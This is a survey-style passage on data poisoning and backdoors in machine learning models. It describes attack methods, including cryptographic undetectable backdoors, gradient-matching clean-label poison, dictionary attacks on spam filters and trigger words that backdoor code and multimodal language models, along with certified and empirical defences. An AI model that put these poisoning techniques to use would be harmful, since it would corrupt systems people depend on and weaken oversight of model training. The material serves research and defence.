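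Their defence trains a new model every month on the latest data and takes a vote among the most recent models. Suppose a publisher sorts headlines into categories using the last 24 monthly models, each trained on a single month's data. If an attack began at most six months ago, it can have affected only the newest six models. Suppose 13 of the 18 older models put a headline under "politics" and the other five put it under "travel". Even if all six newer models answer "travel", "politics" wins by 13 to 11.

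To check duration, the publisher has to test every possible six-month window, because a six-month attack may have happened at any point in the two years. Training each model on several months of data makes this harder. With three months per model, a six-month attack can reach eight models instead of six.

Wang and Feizi tried this on 191,939 *HuffPost* headlines in 41 categories, published over 71 months, and used the last 35 months as test data. Training on only the latest month gave 54% accuracy. With 24 monthly models voting, they could certify a share of the headlines that they call sizable relative to that 54%, against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier or lasted up to 6 to 9 months. They report that voting reduced accuracy only slightly.

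A publisher that already retrains every month needs little extra training, because it keeps the old models. The main difficulty is that old data goes stale. When Wang and Feizi trained a single model on the latest twelve months of data instead of just the latest month, accuracy on world news fell from 59% to 26%, while accuracy on travel rose from 52% to 62%.

The guarantee depends on reliable dates. It holds even if an attacker chooses when to post something, or blocks a genuine item and reposts it later, but not if she can backdate items. The method also does not help against a patient attacker, who may have poisoned every month that the vote covers. In the experiment, each monthly model used the same ready-made language model to turn headlines into numbers. The certificate covers the headlines but not that language model's training text.

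### Exact answers for very small models

Partition and temporal aggregation both require the company to change how it trains. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) instead analyses an ordinary training run by writing the whole run as one optimisation problem. Some variables can only be 0 or 1, such as whether the attacker changed a given example. Others can take any value in a range, such as the model's parameters after each training step. The constraints reproduce the training steps exactly, and the goal is to maximise the damage after training, such as the number of test errors.

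A solver then searches for the most damaging attack and computes a ceiling on the damage any attack can do. Once that attack's damage equals the ceiling, the company knows the exact worst case and has an attack that achieves it. If the solver runs out of time first, the ceiling is still a valid certificate, though it may be higher than the true worst case.

This precision is feasible only for tiny problems. The experiments used a single linear layer and training sets of 80, 100 and 320 examples, with a limit of one hour per problem. On the set of 100, made up of points in two interlocking half-moons, the solver could prove the exact worst case only when fewer than six labels were flipped. On the set of 320, which contained data on diabetes progression, it found the best way to shift 50 of the training values to keep training from converging.

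The proof also covers only one training run. Sosnin and colleagues fix the initial parameters and the order of the examples, and each poisoned example must take the same position in that order as the one it replaces. A company that trains again with different random numbers needs a new proof. Older methods that use looser bounds could certify none of the test predictions on these small problems, although they can handle larger models.

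### Backdoors that queries cannot find

A defender needs to control the training, or at least know everything about it, to obtain any of these certificates. The town that bought an already trained sign reader for its buses can do neither, so it can only look for evidence of a backdoor in the model's answers.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that this search can be hopeless. In its example, a bank hires an outside firm to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The firm uses a digital signature scheme, which has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. Nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the secret key.

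The firm trains an honest model and adds a signature checker. The checker treats part of each loan application, such as the last digits of the amount, as a possible signature of the rest, and overrides the honest model if the signature is valid. The firm can then sell customers small changes to their applications that guarantee approval. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the altered model and the honest one differ. Seeing applications that the firm has already altered doesn't help the bank make new ones.

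The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most cryptographers believe such functions exist, but nobody has proved it. The theorem applies only to defenders with realistic computing power.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove a stronger result for one type of model, which passes its inputs through randomly chosen features. The firm can follow the prescribed training program on the prescribed data and tamper only with the random numbers. Even a bank that sees all the parameters and training data then can't tell the model from one trained honestly, provided certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers think. This backdoor is easier to steal, because anyone who sees one altered input next to the original can work out the key and use it on other inputs.

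In both constructions, the attacker trains the model. An attacker who can only poison the data, for example by putting stickers on road signs, can't add a signature checker or choose the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues think data poisoning probably wouldn't meet their stricter standard, in which the defender sees the parameters, because existing methods look for statistical traces of poison. Their theorem therefore doesn't rule out practical query-only detectors for backdoors that come from poisoned data. A later section covers these detectors.

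A defender may be able to disable a backdoor that nobody can detect. Goldwasser and colleagues show that averaging a model's answers to several copies of an input, each with random noise added, cancels any trigger that is small compared with the noise. The defender needs only query access. The method doesn't help against an attacker who knows the noise level and uses a larger trigger, and enough noise to hide a yellow sticker on a sign might also hide the sign.

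Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who works only through the labels of training data can't get this kind of cryptographic protection. Suppose that m labelled examples are enough for ordinary training to plant the trigger rule in a model. A defender with m labelled examples of her own from the same distribution can then run the same training and get a model that recognises triggers equally well, so the attacker can't plant a rule that is too hard for her to learn.

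Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In one test, a sequence was a trigger if the number in a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers to learn from, the attacker's models were 86% to 94% accurate at telling triggers from other sequences, and the defender's models were 85% to 93% accurate. In the other test, the rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, and both sides' models did no better than guessing.

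This is less useful to an uninformed defender than it sounds. The proof assumes the defender has the model's parameters, the training procedure and a supply of inputs correctly marked as triggers or non-triggers. A company that doesn't know what to look for has no such marked inputs, and Kaneko acknowledges that they may be hard to get. The result is about reconstructing the trigger rule, not noticing that a backdoor exists. It also doesn't cover attackers who tailor the training inputs themselves to a secret key.

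### Backdoors that look like natural features

Even a defender who holds all the training data may be unable to tell whether it contains a backdoor. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc et al., 2023) shows that without some assumption about the structure of the data, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature.

In the watermarked cats example, a picture agency that specialises in cats could have supplied the same 400 photographs in good faith. The resulting set would be identical to the attacker's, as with the square and triangular signs, so any test that looks only at the set must give the same answer whether or not there was an attack.

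Information from outside the training set can help the company tell a backdoor from a natural feature. The company might know who submitted each photograph, or have a trusted collection in which watermarks are equally common on cats and dogs. It can also make an assumption about what backdoors look like. Khaddaj and colleagues find that existing defences depend on assumptions about the data or the attack, often without stating them. Their own detection method has guarantees if the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data. The guarantees don't cover a trigger that is weaker than some natural feature, and if there is no backdoor, a company that trusts the method may throw out a strong natural feature.

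## Experiments with attackers who build poison on a stand-in model

The theorems in the last section allow for an attacker who knows everything. Most experiments have tested a less informed attacker, who builds poison on a stand-in model and hopes it will also work on the victim model. The experiments differ in how closely the stand-in resembles the victim.

### Two nested problems

Suppose a taxi firm predicts fares from distance alone, using least squares to fit a price per kilometre. Its training set has 100 rides, spread evenly from 0 to 10 km, half at €2.40 per km and half at €1.60, so the fitted price is €2.00 per km. An attacker who wants the firm to undercharge can add ten fake rides of up to 10 km each. Ten free rides of 5 km lower the fitted price to €1.86, and ten free rides of 10 km lower it to €1.54. She can't get it any lower, because longer rides affect the fit more and fares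 can't be negative.

Finding the best poison is a bilevel problem, which means an optimisation problem with another one inside it:

outer level: choose D_p to maximise W(θ*)

inner level: θ* is the θ that minimises L(D_tr ∪ D_p, θ)

Here D_tr is the clean training data, D_p is the poison, and L is the loss that the firm minimises on both datasets together. W is the quantity the attacker wants to make large, such as the model's error on ordinary rides. She controls only D_p, which affects W only by changing the fitted parameters θ*.

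With one feature she can find the answer by trying out the corners. With hundreds of features she has to search step by step, and for that she needs to know how θ* moves when she changes some number z in the poison. Training ends where the slope ∇L is zero, and the slope has to be zero again after the change, so

∂(∇L)/∂z + H · dθ*/dz = 0, and therefore dθ*/dz = −H⁻¹ ∂(∇L)/∂z,

where H is the curvature matrix of the training loss. The same balance of slope and curvature gave δ ≈ −εH⁻¹g earlier. She moves z in the direction that raises W, retrains, and repeats until W stops rising.

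Everything the attacker cannot see is in the inner level: the firm's data, its model and loss function, and the random choices in its training. She therefore collects similar data, picks a model that seems likely, and computes θ* for these substitutes. In the taxi example, the substitution doesn't weaken her attack, since she would choose the same corner using another firm's rides.

### Regression with substitute data

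In *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues compared attackers with and without the victim's data. They used three datasets, covering doses of the blood thinner warfarin, loan interest rates, and house prices. They took 1,400 records from each, trained on a third of them, and added poison at rates from 4% to 20%. The white-box attacker knew the training data and the fitted parameters. The "black-box" attacker had only a substitute dataset, but still knew the features and the learning algorithm.

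They tried two attacks. The first was the search described above, which also adjusts the response (the dose, rate or price) of each poisoned example. The second, a statistical shortcut, draws points from a bell-shaped distribution with the same mean and covariance as the data, rounds every feature to one end of its range, and queries the model to decide which extreme response will do the most harm. The shortcut was usually somewhat less effective, but on the house data it took about a tenth of a second, while the search took more than five minutes.

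The table shows the model's error when the attacker worked from substitute data, divided by its error when she had the real training data. A ratio above 1 means the attacker did more damage with the substitute data. Ridge and LASSO are two common forms of linear regression that penalise large weights in different ways.

| Data | Model | Search | Statistical shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin doses | LASSO | 1.09 | 0.97 |
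| Warfarin doses | Ridge | 1.30 | 0.93 |
| Loans | LASSO | 1.03 | 1.11 |
| Loans | Ridge | 1.10 | 0.99 |
| House prices | LASSO | 1.78 | 1.03 |
| House prices | Ridge | 0.48 | 0.89 |

In seven of the twelve cases the attacker did better without the real data. Extra knowledge can't hurt an attacker who finds the true optimum, so the likely reasons are that the search stops at a local optimum and that five runs are too few to rule out chance. The ratios also compare total errors, which pushes them towards 1 wherever neither attacker achieves much, as with the loan data, which were hard to poison. Transfer clearly failed only for ridge regression on house prices. Even there, the white-box attack had raised the error as much as 60-fold, so an attacker who achieves half that increase still ruins the model.

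With the real data and a poison rate of 20%, the search changed the LASSO model's predicted warfarin dose by at least 139% for half of the patients. At a rate of 8%, the change was at least 75% for the same share of patients.

We can learn little from these results about an attacker who doesn't know what kind of model she faces. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2020), who include Oprea from the earlier paper, say in *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* that "black-box" was the wrong label for the earlier paper's setting and call it grey-box.

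Jagielski and colleagues also proposed a defence, TRIM, which doesn't need to know how the attacker made the poison. The defender has to say how many clean examples, n, the training set contains. TRIM then works as follows:

1. It fits the model to n examples chosen at random.
2. It keeps the n examples with the smallest errors under that model, and refits.
3. It repeats the second step until the loss stops falling.

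After the attack with ten free rides of 10 km, the taxi firm's first fit gives about €1.54 per km. The free rides are about €15 off that line, and no genuine ride is more than €9 off. TRIM drops the ten free rides, and the next fit is back at €2.00 per km.

In the experiments, TRIM kept the error within 1% of the unpoisoned model's. Older methods from robust statistics did much worse. Huber regression, which limits the influence of large errors, more than tripled one model's error compared with using no defence.

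TRIM also has a limited guarantee. Suppose there are 20 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones, and the defender finds the best possible n examples to keep. For ordinary least squares, the mean squared error of the resulting line on at least 80 of the clean examples is then at most 1.25 times the error of a line fitted to clean data alone. But TRIM may stop at a worse choice of examples, because it only improves on its current one. Wen and colleagues add that its running time can grow exponentially in the worst case, although in the original tests it needed at most a few dozen rounds and took 0.02 seconds on the house data.

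### Poison that stays close to the honest data

TRIM works in the taxi example because the free rides stand out. Suppose the attacker instead invents ten 10 km rides at €16 each, the same price per kilometre as half of the genuine rides. The prediction falls only to €1.91. Genuine long rides at €2.40 per km now have the largest errors, so TRIM drops ten of them and the prediction falls further, to €1.79, a worse result than with no defence.

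The guarantee allows this because it only limits the new error to a multiple of the old one, and these fares vary so much that even the line fitted to clean data fits them badly.

In January 2026, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, showed the same effect on real data. Their attacker knows the training data and the model but has no idea which defence the victim uses. She maximises

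αW − (1−α)R,

where W is the damage, R the risk of detection, and α a number between 0 and 1 that says how much she cares about damage. To compute R, she takes the honest line and shifts it up and down by one standard deviation of the ordinary errors. She then measures how far the poison lies from each shifted line and multiplies the two results. R is therefore smallest for poison about as far from the honest line as a typical genuine example.

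The experiments covered TRIM, Huber regression and SEVER (which looks for examples with unusual gradients) on four datasets, including loans and Boston house prices. With α = 0.1, most of the defences made the model perform worse than it did with no defence. Even with α = 1, when the attacker ignores detection completely, some defences helped only while the poison rate was below roughly 15%. Results for neural networks were similar, though on the loan data the defences did worse than they did for linear regression.

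Making the attack stealthier also makes it weaker. On undefended models, the error fell as α fell, so a defence with a negative result at α = 0.1 made a fairly mild attack more damaging. Still, the same attack beat several defences without being tailored to any of them, so an attacker loses little by not knowing which defence is in use. The experiments don't test an attacker who also lacks the training data.

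Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also object that most such defences require the defender to specify how much of the data is poisoned. Wen and colleagues suggest that a defender who can't estimate this should assume 20%. A firm that did so with clean data would throw away a fifth of it.

### Pictures with honest labels

The taxi attacker can write down any fare she likes. An attacker whose photographs go to an honest labeller has less freedom, because the labeller will only label a picture "speed limit" if it looks like a speed-limit sign. From 2018 on, researchers found several ways around this constraint for targeted attacks.

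The first was feature collision, from *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018). An image classifier turns a photograph x into a list of numbers φ(x), its features, and the last layer of the network draws a boundary between classes in the space of those features. Let x_t be the target, say the stop sign outside the school, and x_b an ordinary photograph of a speed-limit sign. The attacker looks for the picture x that minimises

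‖φ(x) − φ(x_t)‖² + β‖x − x_b‖².

The first term gives the picture nearly the same features as the stop sign. The second term keeps it close to the speed-limit photograph, so the labeller marks it "speed limit". To fit that label, training moves the boundary until the picture falls on the "speed limit" side. Because their features are so similar, the stop sign usually ends up there too.

Some of the poisoned images were less innocent than this suggests. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) point out in *MetaPoison* that the method's success depended on first overlaying a copy of the target, at 30% opacity, on every poisoned image.

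Feature collision also requires the attacker to know φ, which she does if the sign company fine-tunes a public network. The two pictures may have quite different features in a different network.

*Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) deals with this by surrounding the target with several poisoned pictures. If the target's features are a weighted average of the features of the poisoned pictures, any linear boundary that puts all of those pictures in one class must put the target there as well. To see why, write the last layer's score for "speed limit" as v·φ + b, with a positive score meaning yes. The weights c₁, …, c_k of the average are positive and add up to 1, so the target's score is

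v·(c₁φ₁ + … + c_kφ_k) + b = c₁(v·φ₁ + b) + … + c_k(v·φ_k + b),

which is positive if every score on the right is. The attacker doesn't have to know where the boundary will be. She does still have to surround the target in the victim's feature space, so she builds the pictures to surround it in several stand-in networks at once and hopes that it will be surrounded in the hidden one too.

A target near the edge of the surrounded region may fall outside it when the features shift a little. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020) therefore aims to put the target at the centre, and reports success rates about 50% higher against some victims. Such poison has correct labels but lies among pictures of another class in feature space. A filter can look for this mismatch without any other information about the attack, as in *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019).

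### Victims who train from scratch

All of these methods assume that φ hardly changes after the poison arrives. If the company trains from scratch, φ doesn't exist yet when the attacker makes her pictures, and the poison influences what φ becomes. Feature collision mostly failed in that setting.

The attacker then has to go back to the bilevel problem. For a deep network, H is far too large to invert, and following the effect of a poisoned picture through a whole training run would mean differentiating through something like 100,000 steps. Huang and colleagues looked ahead only two steps. Starting from parameters θ₀, with step size s, they computed

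θ₁ = θ₀ − s∇L(θ₀) and θ₂ = θ₁ − s∇L(θ₁),

where L includes the poisoned pictures, and then changed those pictures so that the network with parameters θ₂ would be more inclined to misread the target.

Poison made on one stand-in worked on that network at that point in its training but failed on a network with a new random start, even one with the same architecture. The attackers therefore used 24 stand-ins, each at a different stage of training, and designed the pictures to work on average across all of them. They restarted each stand-in from new random parameters when its training ended. Making 500 poisoned pictures for CIFAR-10, or 1% of its 50,000 training images, took about six hours on one graphics processor.

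The researchers then tried the poison on Google Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains image classifiers on its customers' data without showing how. They report that it worked and call it the first successful poisoning of models trained there. This is stronger evidence than a test on their own network, because they could not have fitted the attack to the victim's design, even by accident. It is evidence that poison can transfer to a hidden commercial system, but not that an attacker could rely on it. The general method starts from the victim's training images, so it suits someone who can tamper with a known dataset better than someone who puts stickers on signs.

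Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, found a cheaper method, gradient matching. The quickest way to make a network misread the stop sign would be to add the photograph to the training set with the label "speed limit". The attacker can't do that, but she can make pictures that push the parameters in the same direction. Let g_t be the gradient that the mislabelled stop sign would produce, and g_p the sum of the gradients that the poisoned pictures produce with their honest labels. She alters the pictures, within a limit on how far any pixel may change, to maximise

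cos(g_t, g_p) = g_t·g_p / (‖g_t‖ ‖g_p‖).

A small training step of size s along −g_p changes the loss on the mislabelled stop sign by about −s g_t·g_p. When the cosine between g_t and g_p is positive, this loss falls and the network moves a little closer to classifying the stop sign as a speed limit sign. The clean photographs also produce gradients, but these largely cancel out near the end of training, as they did at θ₀ in the earlier derivation.

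The attacker needs one trained stand-in, which she keeps fixed, and about as much computing time as a single pass through the training set. Geiping and colleagues estimate that the 24-network method takes nearly 8,900 such passes. The reduced computation let them attack ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. They changed 0.1% of the training images by less than 8 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel, and a standard network trained from scratch on the altered set misclassified the target. They also report that the method clearly beat other attacks on CIFAR-10 in a benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues.

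In the researchers' basic setting, the attacker knows the victim model's architecture but not its random initial weights, the order of the training images, or how the victim crops and flips them. To make the poison work despite these unknowns, the researchers applied random shifts, crops and flips to it while building it, and restarted the search several times, keeping the best result. Using several stand-in models gave a further gain, which they describe as modest but stable, but took much more computation.

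A common benchmark is useful because an attack's success depends heavily on the training settings. Feature collision is strong against a victim who fine-tunes but weak against one who trains from scratch. Huang and colleagues ran their main experiments without weight decay or data augmentation (random cropping and flipping), both of which many real training programs use, and examined those separately. An attacker who can't see the training procedure doesn't know which of these settings the victim uses.

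### When the stand-in is the wrong model

In *Practical Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Guo and Liu claim that an attacker can use their attack, BlackCard, without knowing the victim model's architecture, parameters or training data. The attacker must still know what the victim classifies and which labels it uses, and must have a stand-in model that does a similar job. For their tests, Guo and Liu used public models as stand-ins or built their own.

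The attacker first retrains the stand-in with the target deliberately mislabelled, so that it makes the mistake she wants. She then builds a picture that looks like an ordinary member of the wrong class but has features close to the target's, and that the retrained network assigns to the wrong class with near certainty. Guo and Liu also push the picture's features away from those of the ordinary member, because the victim might otherwise learn the label from those features instead of the target's.

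| Task | Success with one poisoned picture | Pictures needed for 100% confidence in the wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100% | 4 |
| Clothing | 99.8% | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.4% | 6 |
| German road signs | 98% | 14 |
| Faces (VGG) | 100% | 3 |
| Faces (CASIAN) | 100% | 7 |

With several pictures, the success rate was 100% on every task. These figures overstate the attack's strength because the target was a plain black card. No clean photograph in a set of road signs resembles a black card, so nothing in the training data contradicts the attacker's label. The same was true of the watermark, which appeared in no clean photograph. Guo and Liu also show successful examples with other targets, including a speed-limit sign, but the success rates in the table are for the card.

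Guo and Liu's most useful result is that poison worked better when the stand-in was less accurate than the victim. They paired networks of different accuracy and measured how confident the victim was in the wrong label. On handwritten digits, poison from a stand-in with 83% accuracy made a victim with 98% accuracy 99% confident in the wrong label. When the two networks swapped roles, the confidence was only 8%. On CIFAR-10, poison from the strongest stand-in produced only 0.15% confidence in the weakest victim. Guo and Liu explain that a weaker victim can't pick up the subtle features that a stronger stand-in put into the picture. They expect real victims to use the best model available, so an attacker should choose a mediocre stand-in.

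By 2026 some researchers had turned to the narrower question of which examples an attacker should put a trigger on when she already has the trigger and can change labels. If she can poison only a few examples, a good choice may matter a lot. A stand-in model can help her choose, but the examples chosen may not suit a different victim model.

Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*, studied models that read or repair computer programs. Their triggers are harmless changes to a program, such as adding a condition that is never true or renaming a variable. For each candidate program, the attacker compares the stand-in's output when the trigger is present with its output when the trigger is masked or replaced by something ordinary. She then poisons the programs where the trigger changes the output most.

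With 0.1% of the training set poisoned, a model that looks for bugs gave the attacker's chosen answer 70.7% of the time with one trigger and 73.9% with another. But an unpoisoned model already gave that answer about 56% of the time, so the attack added 14 and 18 percentage points. Choosing programs at random added 4 and 2 points. Renaming variables worked better, succeeding 92.8% of the time.

When the victim had a different architecture from the stand-in, the success rate fell by at most 3.0 points. That is a small loss for the renamed variables, but for the weakest of these triggers it would be about a fifth of what the attack had added. The comparison also covers only the choice of examples. The trigger stays the same and the attacker adds it to the input later, so a poor stand-in can weaken the attack less here than in a clean-label attack, where the attacker uses the stand-in to make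 the poisoned picture.

In *Diversity Matters* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the attacker uses a public network that somebody else trained for another purpose, instead of training a stand-in. She runs the clean training images through this network and uses the resulting features to sort them into groups, one for each example she can poison. She then takes the image nearest the centre of each group, adds the trigger and changes the label. This avoids poisoning several near-duplicates. The choice of images does not depend on the trigger or the victim's model, so she can reuse it with any trigger.

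They poisoned 20 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, and between 23 and 150 images in two other collections. Attack success averaged 96.3% over the three collections and two triggers, 4.6 points above the best rival method in each case, with little loss of clean accuracy. They call this attacker black-box because she knows nothing about the victim's architecture or training, but she has the entire clean training set and can alter any image and its label. In the earlier examples, the volunteer with access to the bird-photo collection could do this, unlike the person with the yellow squares.

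## Experiments with attackers who use no model

The attackers in the last section built or chose their poison using their own model or a public one. The person with the yellow squares has no model, so she can only write, photograph or label something and leave it where the victim will collect it. Researchers have tried this kind of attack on spam filters, image classifiers and language models. In some experiments, a few dozen or a few hundred poisoned examples were enough, however large the training set was. In others, ordinary data outweighed the poison unless the attacker controlled a fair share of the training set.

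### Teaching a spam filter that ordinary words mean spam

In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a free spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. Their attacker wants the filter to throw out legitimate mail, whereas spammers were already padding their messages with innocent words to get them past filters. A user who keeps losing real messages may switch the filter off and then see all the spam. A dishonest contractor may also want to stop a customer from receiving a rival's bid.

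The attacker may know only what language the victim's mail is in. She can write the body of a message but not its header. Her messages enter the training set correctly labeled "spam", so this is a clean-label attack.

SpamBayes gives every word a score. Let N_S and N_H be the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training set, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) the numbers of each that contain the word w. The score is

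P(w) = N_H N_S(w) / (N_H N_S(w) + N_S N_H(w)).

The filter scores each word by comparing how common it is in spam with how common it is in legitimate mail. A score near 0 is a sign of legitimate mail, and a score near 1 is a sign of spam. If only a few messages contain the word, the filter pulls its score towards a preset value. To judge a new message, the filter takes up to 150 words with the most extreme scores and combines them into a message score between 0 and 1. By default, a message scoring up to 0.15 counts as legitimate, one scoring above 0.9 counts as spam, and anything in between counts as "unsure".

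The attacker sends messages that each contain a whole dictionary. Every one of them adds 1 to N_S(w) for every word in the dictionary. Suppose the training set has 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and she sends 101 more. Three words that start with the same score end up with very different ones:

| Messages that contain the word (legitimate / spam) | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
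| 2,000 / 200 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 50 / 5 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| 10 / 1 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

The common word's score hardly changes, because thousands of ordinary messages outweigh the attack, but the rare words become signs of spam. Since the filter uses the most extreme scores, a legitimate message with enough rare words risks being marked as spam.

An attacker needs no model to decide what to send. Adding a word to her message does not change the score of any other word, and a message's score never falls when the score of one of its words rises. So if she knows nothing about the victim's mail, she should include every word she can.

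Nelson and colleagues tested this on a public collection of 92,189 messages based on the mail of the energy company Enron. They trained the filter on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and added attack messages at rates from 0.1% to 10%. One word list was an English dictionary of 98,568 words. Another contained the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet discussion groups, and it did more damage because it included slang and common misspellings. With 101 attack messages built from the Usenet list, or 1% of the training set, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail.

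The 1% figure understates the size of the attack because it counts messages rather than words. At 2%, the 204 Usenet messages contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail, so poison made up about 86% of the text. Nelson and colleagues point this out, and add that the number of messages is easier to notice than the number of words.

An attacker who knows something about a particular message can use much shorter attack messages. If the target were the rival's bid, she would include the names of the competing company, its products and its staff. The researchers simulated this by letting the attacker guess each word of a target message with a fixed probability. They used a mailbox of 5,000 messages, 20 targets and 300 attack messages (6% of the mailbox, though the paper gives 16%). When the attacker guessed 30% of the words, the filter changed its classification of 60% of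 the targets. When she guessed half of the words and used 100 attack messages, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time.

### Rejecting mail that makes the filter worse

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. Before the filter learns from a new message, the defender tests what the message would do:

1. Draw 20 messages from the existing mail for training and 50 for testing.
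2. Train one small filter on the 20 messages, and another on the same 20 plus the new one.
3. Count how many more of the 50 test messages the second filter gets wrong.
4. Do this for five random draws and take the average. If the new message does too much harm, discard it.

The training set is tiny on purpose. One message among 21 has a much larger effect than one among 10,000, so the harm is easy to measure.

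In a preliminary test, every dictionary message reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average. The worst of 120 ordinary spam messages reduced it by 4.4. A cut-off between these two numbers caught all the attack messages and no others. On the SpamBayes mailing list that April, Justin Mason suggested that RONI might be worth implementing. Van Gasse (2008) replied, in *interesting paper*, that he already did something similar by intuition when he trained his filter by hand.

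RONI does not require the defender to know which words the attacker uses. But it works only if the 50 test messages are trustworthy and the attack does damage on mail the defender already has. It failed against the attack on a single future message because the small filters did no worse on the old mail. The sign company's held-out photographs do not reveal the yellow-square attack for the same reason.

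The researchers also tried moving the two cut-offs, 0.15 and 0.9, to fit the poisoned filter's scores. The filter then stopped putting legitimate mail in the spam folder, but it marked almost all spam as "unsure", even when the attacker controlled only 1% of the mail.

### Flipping labels at random

An attacker who can change training labels doesn't need to write anything. Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam tested this on eight malware detectors in *Analysis of Label-Flip Poisoning Attack on Machine Learning Based Malware Detector* (2023). Their data described 216,352 Windows files, about 65% of them malware. They swapped the labels of a random 10% of the training files in each class, and then of 20%. The most accurate detector, which gives a new file the label of the most similar training files, fell from 97.4% accuracy to 86.6% with 10% of labels swapped and 82.2% with 20%.

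This is weak evidence. Before the attack, one of the eight detectors classified only 59.7% of the test files correctly. If the test files had the same mix of malware and harmless files, calling every file malware would have been more accurate. The paper concludes that all the models got worse, but one neural network's accuracy rose from 71.9% to 83.3% after the first round of flips.

The result for logistic regression is also odd. Random flips in both directions should have changed this simple model very little, because it had only 54 features and about 184,000 training files. Yet its accuracy fell from 92.3% to 83.3%. An unchanged model scored against test labels that were 10% wrong would have had almost the same accuracy, 0.9 × 92.3 + 0.1 × 7.7 = 83.9%. Aryal and colleagues state that they poisoned only the training data, so this may be a coincidence, but somebody should repeat the experiment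 before relying on it.

### Five photographs among 600,000

The attacks described so far made a model worse in general or blocked one message, whereas a backdoor leaves ordinary performance unchanged. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), Chen, Liu and colleagues tried to plant a backdoor under what they called the weakest assumptions in the poisoning literature. Their attacker knows neither the victim's model nor any of its training data, and can add only a few examples.

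The main case is an office where a camera recognises employees' faces and opens doors. A member of the team that collects the training photographs adds a few of her own, labelled with a senior colleague's name. She needs no knowledge of the system, but she must be able to get falsely labelled photographs into the training set, which the sticker attacker cannot do.

Chen and colleagues used two face recognition systems and a training set of about 600,000 photographs, and tried two kinds of trigger:

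- **One photograph.** The attacker wants the system to recognise one particular face, and pictures similar to it, as the colleague. Five poisoned photographs were enough.
- **A pattern.** The attacker wants anybody who carries a certain pattern to pass as the colleague. About 50 poisoned photographs gave an attack success rate above 90%.

Five photographs are about 0.0008% of the training set, and 50 are about 0.008%. Earlier poisoning studies had often assumed about 20%. It makes sense that the second case takes more photographs, since the network has to learn to respond to the pattern regardless of the face behind it.

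The pattern can be a physical object, such as the ordinary reading glasses used in one demonstration. Different people who wore the glasses in front of the camera could pass as the target, but another pair did not work.

Gu and colleagues published BadNets in the same year. They also added a pattern to training images and gave those images the attacker's label, but they studied a customer who pays an outside firm to train the model, as lecture notes from Northeastern University explain. The firm can test the backdoor before delivery and add more poison if it does not work. Chen and colleagues' insider has to choose the photographs without being able to test the backdoor first.

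### One word, one logo and one link

Image systems have changed a lot since 2017. In *Token by Token, Compromised*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) attacked models that produce both pictures and text. These models predict each token, a small piece of text or image, from the ones before it. After drawing a picture, they can write about it.

The attacker wants an ordinary word in a user's request to make the model produce a picture containing a certain symbol, followed by a text containing a phrase or link of her choice. Users type this trigger word unknowingly, so the attacker does not have to be present. She plants two kinds of training pair. One kind pairs a request containing the trigger word with a picture containing the symbol, and the other pairs that picture with the attacker's text. The trigger word and the text never appear in the same pair. After the attack, the trigger word leads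 the model to draw the symbol, and the symbol in its own picture then leads it to write the text.

Braun and colleagues fine-tuned two public models, Liquid and JanusPro, on 100 poisoned pairs mixed with 9,900 clean ones. They made the poisoned pictures with a public image generator and the texts with a commercial language model, but did not optimise the poison against any stand-in model. The table shows how often both the symbol and the chosen text appeared.

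| Trigger word and symbol | Liquid | JanusPro |
|---|---|---|
| "proud", rainbow flag | 48.4% | 90.3% |
| "freedom", anarchy symbol | 57.2% | 78.8% |
| "smart", pear logo | 28.3% | 20.3% |
| Average | 44.6% | 63.1% |

The paper's abstract gives only the average for JanusPro. The range matters more to an attacker who cannot test anything, because she would not know beforehand that her logo is much harder to plant than a rainbow flag.

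When the researchers paired the word "proud" directly with the text instead of linking the two through the picture, joint success fell to 14.8% on Liquid and 22.7% on JanusPro. They explain that the model has to draw a picture before it writes, which weakens the trigger word's effect.

They also tried an unusual trigger, a Greek letter that looks exactly like the Latin "o", in tests that planted only the symbol. Averaged over the three symbols and both models, it succeeded 60.5% of the time, against 59.3% for the ordinary words. One would expect a larger advantage, because hardly any clean text contains the Greek letter.

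A developer can disrupt the two-step attack by training on every pair in both directions, from text to picture and from picture to text. The poisoned picture is then paired with two different texts, the request and the attacker's message. On Liquid, training in both directions cut joint success to between 0% and 7.8%, but it does not remove a backdoor that affects only pictures or only text.

### 250 documents

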